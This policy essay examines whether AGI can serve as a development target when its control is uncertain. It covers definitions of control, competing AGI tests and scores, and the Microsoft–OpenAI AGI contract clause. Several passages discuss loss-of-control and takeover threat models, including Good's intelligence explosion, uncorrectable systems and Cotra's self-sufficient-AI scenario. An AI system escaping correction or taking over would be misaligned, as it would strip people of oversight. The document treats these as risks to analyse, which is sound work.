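# AGI as a development target when its control is uncertain

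## What AGI and control mean, and what a finish line must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives roughly this as the common definition in its short briefing *AGI* and adds that sources differ. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, or than large organisations of people, at nearly all such tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build AGI; METR cites OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek.

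A development target is a stated capability that an organisation arranges its work to reach. People often talk about AGI as more than a target, as the end of a race. It is unclear whether AGI can be an end point, because nobody can yet show that such a system would stay under human control. Controllability is whether people can keep a given system under control. It differs from capability and from alignment, the degree to which a system tries to do what people intend or value. For example, people might be unable to stop a well-aligned system, yet be able to contain a badly aligned one with restrictions it cannot get past.

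### From a warning to a company goal

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which names it alongside molecular manufacturing (self-copying machines that build goods from the molecule up) as a technology that could set off an arms race. The paper argues that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but arms factories that ran themselves would let a country multiply its forces very quickly, so rivals of roughly equal strength would each feel pressure to start first. Gubrud's definition, which METR reproduces, covers systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The paper treats these systems as a hazard and discusses arms control and collective security as a response.

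AI researchers got the term from a different source. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book in about 2002 and wanting a less controversial title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The main alternative, "strong AI", implied that existing systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel liked the new phrase well enough, though he admitted that no real system is totally general and that "intelligence" has no clear definition.

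At that stage, researchers used the term AGI mainly to distinguish it from narrow AI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term was a reaction by researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a put-down because it implied that some researchers were doing meaningful work and the rest were making no progress.

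OpenAI made the contrast into a corporate objective. Its April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Under the charter, the company will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" directly, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so. Other definitions exist, and the differences matter once money or rules depend on them. OpenAI's definition leaves out safety, although its mission includes it, so a system that met the definition would count as AGI even if nobody could stop it.

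The goal has become vaguer since. In a 2024 interview reported by Scientific American, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI no longer seemed like "a moment in time". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious alignment or safety problems before going further. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the change as a shift of attention from the future towards the present.

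### The last invention, on one condition

The idea of a machine that finishes something is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. That is close to what people now call superintelligence.

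Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process by which AI systems improve AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

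Under Good's proviso, people build the machine first and then learn from it how to control it, rather than working that out before they switch it on. They would have to trust its answer before they had any independent way to check it, so the proviso depends almost entirely on the machine being "docile", a word Good does not explain. No one could confirm the condition in advance, because the advice would come from a machine that had not yet been built.

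Good himself also leaves the condition out of the paper's conclusions. There he repeats that the machine will be the last invention people need to make, and he thinks it more probable than not that someone will build it within the twentieth century.

Good was more careful about the machine's value. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might instead become redundant. That seems right, because there is a much stronger case that the machine's effect would be enormous than that it would be good.

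Concern about control goes back further. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting that machines would at some stage "take control".

### What it means to be in control

"Control", like "AGI", has no settled meaning. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that even long treatments of loss of control tend not to establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. This definition excludes goals that come true whatever anyone does, so humanity does not control the sunrise. It also excludes success by luck, so someone who plans to win the lottery is not in control, even if they win.

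Being in control takes four things, which Chin and colleagues illustrate with a thermostat and a delivery company:

- Someone has to set goals and be able to reset them. A thermostat cannot do this; the person who chooses 20°C does. A delivery company does it constantly, for instance when bad weather closes a road and it has to reroute, delay or cancel a load.
- There has to be a working control loop, in which the system senses its surroundings, decides, intervenes, and then senses again to see what changed.
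- The system needs enough capacity to handle disturbances. The technical name is requisite variety, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a heater that reads the temperature once a year.
- The goals of any subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. Drivers have to want the parcels to arrive on time. Whether a driver also wants to learn the guitar is irrelevant.

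Capacity and alignment often conflict. When the company gives its drivers more discretion, it copes better with surprises, but the drivers also have more ways to pursue goals other than the company's. This trade-off is probably much stronger for AGI, since the target itself requires subsystems with very large capacity.

Nobody has or needs absolute control. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. We can instead ask who is in control, and of which goal. Chin and colleagues write this as a function *f(g, s)*, which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it, and returns yes if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it, and no otherwise. The same organisation can get a yes for one of its goals and a no for another.

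Chin and colleagues remark that Google DeepMind can count as being in control with respect to AGI, since it makes meaningful progress towards it. If *g* is instead "keep the resulting system correctable", the same company may well not be in control, and at present nobody can point to an *s* that would clearly put it in control.

### Controlling a machine and keeping society in control

Most writers who discuss loss of control mean that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. METR describes a range from people passively giving up oversight to AI systems actively undermining it. Chin and colleagues want the term to also cover losing control of things people care about, such as a reliable food supply or functioning institutions. Either kind of control can be lost without the other.

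People can keep control of AI systems and still lose control over their society. For example, fake evidence takes much less work to make with AI than to check. Courts can lose their ability to establish facts as a result, even if every image generator involved does exactly what its user asks, its developer can switch it off at any moment, and no AI system has gained control of anything. A government could also use perfectly obedient AI systems to restrict what its citizens can say, which would increase its own control and reduce theirs.

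Conversely, people might keep control over what matters to them without directly commanding every AI system. The delivery company gets its parcels delivered by setting constraints and incentives for drivers, without steering the trucks itself. But it is doubtful how far this approach extends to AI. Incentives work on drivers because the company can notice when they fail and has the power to respond, and a system much more capable than its overseers might deprive them of both abilities. Chin and colleagues allow for an extreme case in which AI creates more disturbance than any human system can handle. In that case, losing control of AI would be much the same as losing control of society.

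The drawback of their definition is its breadth. They say the potential for loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time and requires nothing close to superintelligence. One of their examples is an airline chatbot that promised a discount against company policy. A term that covers both that and the end of human oversight is of little use until someone specifies who has lost control, and of what. A phrase like "AGI under human control" in a company's plan needs the same detail. A developer can try to deliver a system that its operators can correct and stop, but it cannot by itself ensure that courts and governments still work once millions of people use that system.

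### Three requirements for a finish line

A development target works as a finish line if it meets three requirements:

- It is recognisable: people can tell when they have reached it.
- It settles something: once people reach it, a race ends, a duty begins or a decision falls due.
- It is worth crossing.

The Moon landing, which Chin and colleagues use as an example of a government setting and reaching a goal, met all of these requirements about as well as any large project has. Everyone could see the landing, and it settled who had got there first. The goal that President Kennedy announced in 1961 also included bringing the astronaut home safely, so stranding the crew would have counted as a failure, and the safe return was as easy to check as the landing.

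AGI does worse on each count. It will be hard to recognize if, as the head of a leading developer expects, there is no moment of arrival. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a serious attempt to have the target settle something. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, typically once that project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That promise ties a real consequence to AGI before anyone reaches it. But Good guessed that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If that is even roughly right, reaching human level would settle rather little, since the next and larger step would follow soon after.

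Better definitions and agreements could in principle fix both of those weaknesses, but uncertain control is harder to fix that way. Suppose that everyone accepted one test for AGI, and that a treaty ended the race once a system passed it. Let *B* be the benefit if people keep control of the system, *H* the harm if they lose it, and *p* the probability that they keep it. Compared with not building the system, building it is worthwhile on average only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that *p* must exceed *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be nine times the benefit, *p* must be above 90%. A capability test gives some information about *B* and *H*, which probably both grow with what the system can do, but almost none about *p*. So even with an agreed test and treaty, people could be certain that a system was AGI without knowing whether building it was a good idea.

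People often take steps of uncertain value, but they can usually change course afterwards. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna cut its workforce and credited AI chatbots, then admitted that it had gone too far and resumed hiring. Klarna could correct its misjudgement because it kept the ability to reset its goals. Losing control of a very capable system could take that ability away.

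A better reply is that staying put has risks too. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Someone who believes that should accept a lower *p* than the formula requires. How much lower depends on how dangerous staying put is, but accepting a lower *p* does not make the estimate of *p* any more certain.

A target can fail as a finish line and still be useful as a direction of work. A direction needs no agreed test because it only has to help people choose between projects. A mathematician can set out to prove a theorem without knowing which theorem it will be, and a research department can aim at "progress". In the same discussion, Chin and colleagues mention DeepMind's aim, which is plausible enough to organise work around even though the definition of AGI is contested. AGI served as such a direction in the 2000s, when it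 drew researchers back towards general systems.

Problems arise when people attach the consequences of a finish line, such as a promise to stop competing or a claim that the hard part is over, to a goal that is only a direction. A direction also has no stopping point, so a company that treats AGI purely as a direction will go on to the next, more capable system unless someone decides otherwise. Each time, someone has to judge again whether that system is worth building while its control is uncertain.

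## Defining the target so that it can be tested

People can recognise AGI only if its definition leads to a test that different assessors would score in roughly the same way. The best-known definitions fall short of this to varying degrees, and they measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups them into five families by what each counts as an achievement, plus a position that sets no threshold.

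### What each definition counts

AGI is commonly defined as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. This definition can't be tested until someone chooses the tasks and the people to compare the system with. "Better than a human" could mean better than the median adult or better than every specialist. Someone who chooses the tasks after seeing the results can pick ones that the system passes.

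Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework classifies systems on a grid instead of setting a single threshold. As Aguilera Briones describes it, one axis is how well a system performs relative to people, from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". The other is how wide a range of tasks it covers, so a superb chess program and a mediocre generalist fall in different cells. Autonomy has a separate scale. The framework rated the leading language models of its time as "emerging AGI", the lowest level. It describes what good tests would look like but does not supply them.

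Economic definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, are based on the work a system could take over. Small changes in their wording can matter a lot. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Those forecasts predate the 2026 models and are probably of little use as dates, but they differ by 69 years for two milestones that sound almost the same.

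*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI psychometrically, as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition. Psychologists built the theory from a century of test results, and most modern intelligence tests follow it.

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to any definition based on performance, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. His definition instead measures how efficiently a system learns to do things it was not prepared for. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test this with puzzles that people find easy and that a system cannot solve from memory.

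Some writers refuse to define AGI. They hold that any definition of intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities matter, so no evidence about what systems can do will settle the question.

### One system, several verdicts

The choice of family would matter less if a system that passed one test usually passed the others. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI spoke of AGI as having arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement included a definition, and whether Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on which definition we use.

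Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies a definition of AGI that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier and concludes that Astra meets it at the first of four stages.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's benchmark, puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment where it must work out the goal without instructions. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reports that leading models scored under 1% and people 100% at the launch in March 2026. When the benchmark's organisers tested Astra six months later, it scored 62.7% with their standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society. Astra is therefore close to the maximum score only if the adapter counts as part of the system. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (Huxiu, 2026), an article from a Chinese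 technology site, adds that Astra invented its own notation for these environments and was more efficient than the median person. But it discarded the notation afterwards, so it could not build on it in later tasks.

The charter's economic definition does not include a success rate, so it leaves open whether a given system meets it. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Most employers would care more about the second figure. The same article describes a San Francisco shop that fell behind on rent and lost $62,000 in four months while an AI system ran it alone.

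Arguments that AGI has arrived often combine two of these standards. Aguilera Briones examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The phrase "well-educated adult" suggests the psychometric standard, which covers the whole range of abilities, but the evidence covers only a selection of tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a performance definition.

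### The arithmetic of an AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the most detailed scoring scheme. They divide cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. In October 2025 they published scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
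| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say what is odd about a picture | 0 | 4 |
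| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total is an ordinary average of the ten domain scores, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. A system that is perfect in nine domains but has no long-term memory storage would score 90%. It would look nearly finished, yet it would forget every conversation and every lesson from its work. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example as a warning and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

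A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

Neither method is correct in general, because the right one depends on how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) therefore averages over many methods. Each method raises the scores to a power *p*, averages them, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains pull the result down more. At 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean. The coherence score is the average result as *p* runs from −1 to 1.

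On the Hendrycks data, GPT-5 has a coherence score of 24% and GPT-4 has 7%. Fourati starts from a slightly different total for GPT-5, 58%, but this hardly matters compared with the treatment of zeros. Fourati lists a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although its memory score is zero, because the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The 16% is almost meaningless as a measure of GPT-5, since a replacement value a thousand times smaller would halve it. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice and would still be about 22% with a true zero. The imaginary system with nine perfect domains would have a coherence score of about 36%, against an ordinary average of 90%.

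Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's results on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since those benchmarks measure something narrower and have their own arbitrary scales. The coherence score is more useful for showing how much the headline figure depends on the averaging method.

Changing the weights does not necessarily lower the score of a system without memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience, while a slow one can still learn. But the illustrative weights Reynolds derives from human intelligence research give memory storage only 7%. With those weights, the system with nine perfect domains and no memory would score 93%, and GPT-5 would rise to about 64%. Reynolds's proposal to retest models after a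 delay, without the earlier context, is more helpful, because a model might score 70% on reasoning problems and then 30% on similar ones a day later.

A high enough pass mark also helps, because no system can reach 95% with a zero in any domain. Even a system that had perfect scores in every other domain would need half the points for memory. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% probability that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but think long-term memory will take a breakthrough.

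These scores are now old. In August 2026 the project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also relied on the published table. There appears to be no AGI score for any 2026 model. On a separate capabilities index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. Leading models have clearly improved since GPT-5, but nobody can convert the difference into an AGI score or infer from it whether the gap in memory has closed.

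Tests designed for people also may not measure the same abilities in machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychometric tests. The ranking did not match the models' behavior on corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those results concern attitudes rather than abilities, but they show that a test designed for people can fail to measure the same thing in models.

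The word "general" raises a related problem. In psychology, general intelligence is the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. This tendency makes a single score informative. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI models. On four benchmarks, one common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024, when specialised reasoning models appeared. The later group contained just four models, so this could easily be noise. If the trend is real, a single number will become a worse summary of AI systems as they improve.

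### Judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to compare definitions without first deciding which is true. The purpose is public adjudication, meaning that independent assessors should be able to settle whether a given system qualifies. The framework rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability:** whether the definition leads to a test that a system could fail.
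- **Generality:** whether it requires breadth, with the domains fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for.
- **Autonomy:** whether it states clearly if a system must act on its own or may rely on prompts.
- **Reference standard:** whether it specifies who or what the system has to match.
- **Stability:** whether results from different years remain comparable.

| Family | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability |
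|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
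| Refusal to define | Low | – | – | – | – |

No definition gets a high rating for stability. Even with the well-run ARC-AGI benchmark, scores stop being comparable whenever the organisers replace it with a harder version. The psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions have identical ratings, although they measure different things and a system could easily meet one but not the other. The framework can therefore rule out poor definitions but gives no basis for choosing between the two best.

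A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones keeps these facts out of the ratings because a company's interest in a definition does not make the definition wrong. OpenAI wrote its charter definition and can revise it internally, and nobody has the job of certifying that a system meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains largely from existing theory, but they chose the tests and weights and did the scoring themselves. Forrester wrote its own definition and declared that Astra had met it, though it published the definition first.

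Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other assessors would give the same ratings. The individual ratings are best read as one informed opinion. Readers can take less of the audit on trust, since anyone can check who wrote a definition and who may change it.

### Whether the concept is incoherent or only vague

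Some critics think the concept of AGI is itself flawed and that better definitions will not help. Calling something "intelligent", much like calling it "art", both describes and praises it, so people who agree about everything a system can do may still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Aguilera Briones largely accepts this and compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which competent users dispute without end.

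This does not show that the concept of AGI is incoherent. An incoherent concept, such as "the largest prime number", has requirements that nothing could meet together. But a single system could in principle pass the performance, economic, psychometric and learning tests, and a spam filter fails all of them. AGI is therefore a vague concept, with clear cases at both ends and disputed ones in between.

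Vague concepts such as love and justice can still guide people, as Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in a 2026 essay. Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI systems were so far from every part of the cloud that the differences among these ideas did not matter, and "AGI" usefully marked the contrast with narrow AI. Today's systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so the term now means very different things to different listeners. Toner thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

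Toner's argument relies on AI abilities being uneven. If systems had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a graduate, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the vagueness would have done little harm. GPT-5's scores range from 0 to 10 points across the domains, which is good evidence that improvement has been uneven.

The argument also weakens the case for using AGI to direct research. A loosely defined goal can guide work while systems are far from it, but not once they are close. A research team that wants a higher AGI score should work on long-term memory. Under the economic definition, it should probably work on reliability over long tasks, and on Chollet's view it should work on learning from few examples. These projects overlap, but the team can no longer tell from the goal "build AGI" which should come first.

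How precise a definition of AGI needs to be depends on its use. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition for settling disputes has to be exact, whereas one that triggers early precautions can allow some false alarms. A vague definition may therefore be adequate for deciding to start preparing, but not for a contract or a law.

### Narrower milestones

Toner recommends that people who expect AGI to change everything name the specific development that would cause the change. She offers four candidates:

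- Fully automated AI research and development, which could start rapid self-improvement.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

Unlike a general score, each of these comes with a reason to care about it. Some are easier to test than others. A company can measure how much of its research still needs people, but there is no agreed test for consciousness.

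Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can create pandemic pathogens and AI that can carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids. A system with no long-term memory and a mediocre AGI score might still be able to do one of these things, so waiting for AGI before acting could be too late.

Ajeya Cotra gives the fullest account of self-sufficient AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI would be self-sufficient once a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations and robots, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to repair their buildings and power supply, mine and purify raw materials, manufacture chips, and find substitutes for anything that ran out. Around New Year 2026, Cotra thought AI might become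 self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

Cotra's definition deliberately depends on what people have built as well as on what AI could do. If AI systems could run power stations but people still ran every station, the milestone would not be met. Cotra expects a short delay between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it, because companies in the AI supply chain will automate as soon as they can. The milestone is also directly linked to catastrophe, because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

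The definition is much clearer than any definition of AGI. Nobody can run the test, but assessors could check which jobs in the supply chain still need a person. Cotra expects a period in which people do a few scattered tasks and it is unclear how easily they could be replaced. Self-sufficiency would also remove one of the main reasons AI systems have to keep people alive, so it makes more sense as a warning than as a goal. The warning may come late, because Cotra thinks that AI systems could take over while still depending on people for physical work, and that safeguards should therefore not wait for self-sufficiency.

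### Whether superintelligence is a clearer target

Toner suggests the term "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. She grants that it is also vague, but recommends it because current systems are still far enough from superintelligence for the term to give a useful sense of direction.

Definitions of superintelligence are no more precise than those of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, which leaves "greatly" and "virtually all" undefined. Cotra complains that people interpret such phrases in very different ways. The standard of comparison is also less settled than for AGI, since outperforming the best engineer is much easier than outperforming a company of ten thousand engineers.

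The one advantage of superintelligence as a target is that the choice of test would matter less, because a system far enough above people would pass the performance, economic, psychometric and learning tests together. But people would agree that a system qualified only once it was well past the disputed region, and they would still have trouble saying when it had crossed the threshold.

Superintelligence is also harder to measure. The AGI score stops at 100%, so it cannot distinguish a system slightly better than an educated adult from one vastly better. Beyond that point, assessors need problems whose answers they can check but could not have found themselves. Mathematics has many such problems, and Huxiu counts machine-checkable proofs among Astra's main advances. Long-term strategy and policy advice have few, because a bad plan can look good for years. Superintelligence is therefore mainly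 a more distant target, and by Toner's own reasoning the word will become as unhelpful as "AGI" once systems get close to it.

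## Deciding who declares arrival and what it triggers

A precise definition of AGI doesn't settle who decides whether it has been met or what happens then. Microsoft and OpenAI had to settle both questions because, from 2019 to April 2026, their partnership contract attached legal consequences to the arrival of AGI. They changed those terms more than once before dropping them. About four months later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era".

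### A clause that seemed safe to sign

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) said in its announcement that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. It chose instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them.

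OpenAI's for-profit arm was legally bound to pursue the mission of the nonprofit that controlled it. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the six members of the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover any system that the board put in that category, so Microsoft was paying for OpenAI's technology only up to a point that OpenAI alone would decide.

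The contract's definition of AGI became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement repeats almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described something much more demanding. He wrote that AGI would master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system could take over most paid work without coming close to that standard.

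Microsoft accepted these terms, including the vague trigger, because it did not expect them to matter. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, said he had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI", according to court documents quoted by GeekWire.

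### The $100 billion test

By 2023 the possibility was harder to dismiss, and the two companies made a new, undisclosed agreement. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's December 2024 account of it. OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once its systems could earn all the profits that Microsoft and the other early investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older requirement about outperforming people, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

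The companies gave no public reason for the change, but it meant that OpenAI could not use AGI to cut off its investors until it had a system capable of earning enough to pay them in full. That is sensible protection for investors, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends on competition as well as ability. Two companies with equally intelligent systems might undercut each other until neither could earn $100 billion, while a company with a narrower product and no rivals might manage it. The test also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have had to forecast OpenAI's earnings to apply it, and that forecast could be disputed.

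People outside the contract also had an interest in whether AGI was declared. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that the suit asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-4 at 27%. A jury might have had to decide whether the model was AGI, even though AI researchers had no agreed test for it.

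In 2025 the clause became a bargaining chip when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit business. Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, describes a relationship so strained that OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust complaint, and says Microsoft no longer believed that OpenAI could achieve AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft also worried about a premature declaration. These attitudes are consistent because Microsoft stood to lose its rights when OpenAI declared AGI, and had no guarantee that the declaration would be true.

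### The expert panel and the end of the clause

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement. Microsoft, which held a stake of roughly 27% valued at about $135 billion, supported OpenAI's restructuring and got better terms on AGI in return. OpenAI could still declare that AGI had arrived, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would also lose much less than before if the panel verified it, because its licence to models and products now included systems built after AGI.

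| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI declares, experts verify | No one |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Pre-AGI systems only | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Pre-AGI terms only | Until experts verify AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |

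Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also have ended once AGI was verified or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist.

The panel was better than letting an interested party decide alone. But the announcement did not name the panel's members, explain who would choose them, or give the definition they were to apply. Under the published terms, the panel could reject a claim by OpenAI that AGI had arrived, but it could not begin the process itself if OpenAI made no claim.

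On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement. They said they wanted to make clear that the new deals did not alter their existing partnership. The statement, which Microsoft published, said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether AGI has been achieved were unchanged, but it again did not give the definition.

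Two months later, the clause was gone. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not contain the word AGI, but Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause had ended, and notes that The Verge had reached the same conclusion.

Officially, both companies wanted flexibility and predictability. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, more specifically attributes the changes to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon Web Services, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. So the clause seems to have ended as part of a trade over cloud computing, rather than because anyone had concluded that AGI was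 near, far off, or impossible to define. The companies replaced it with calendar dates, which neither side can dispute.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing beforehand, Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He guessed that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen's (2026) article of the same name.

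When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He had already described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler thinks OpenAI now uses AGI as a marketing term and has nothing to lose by doing so.

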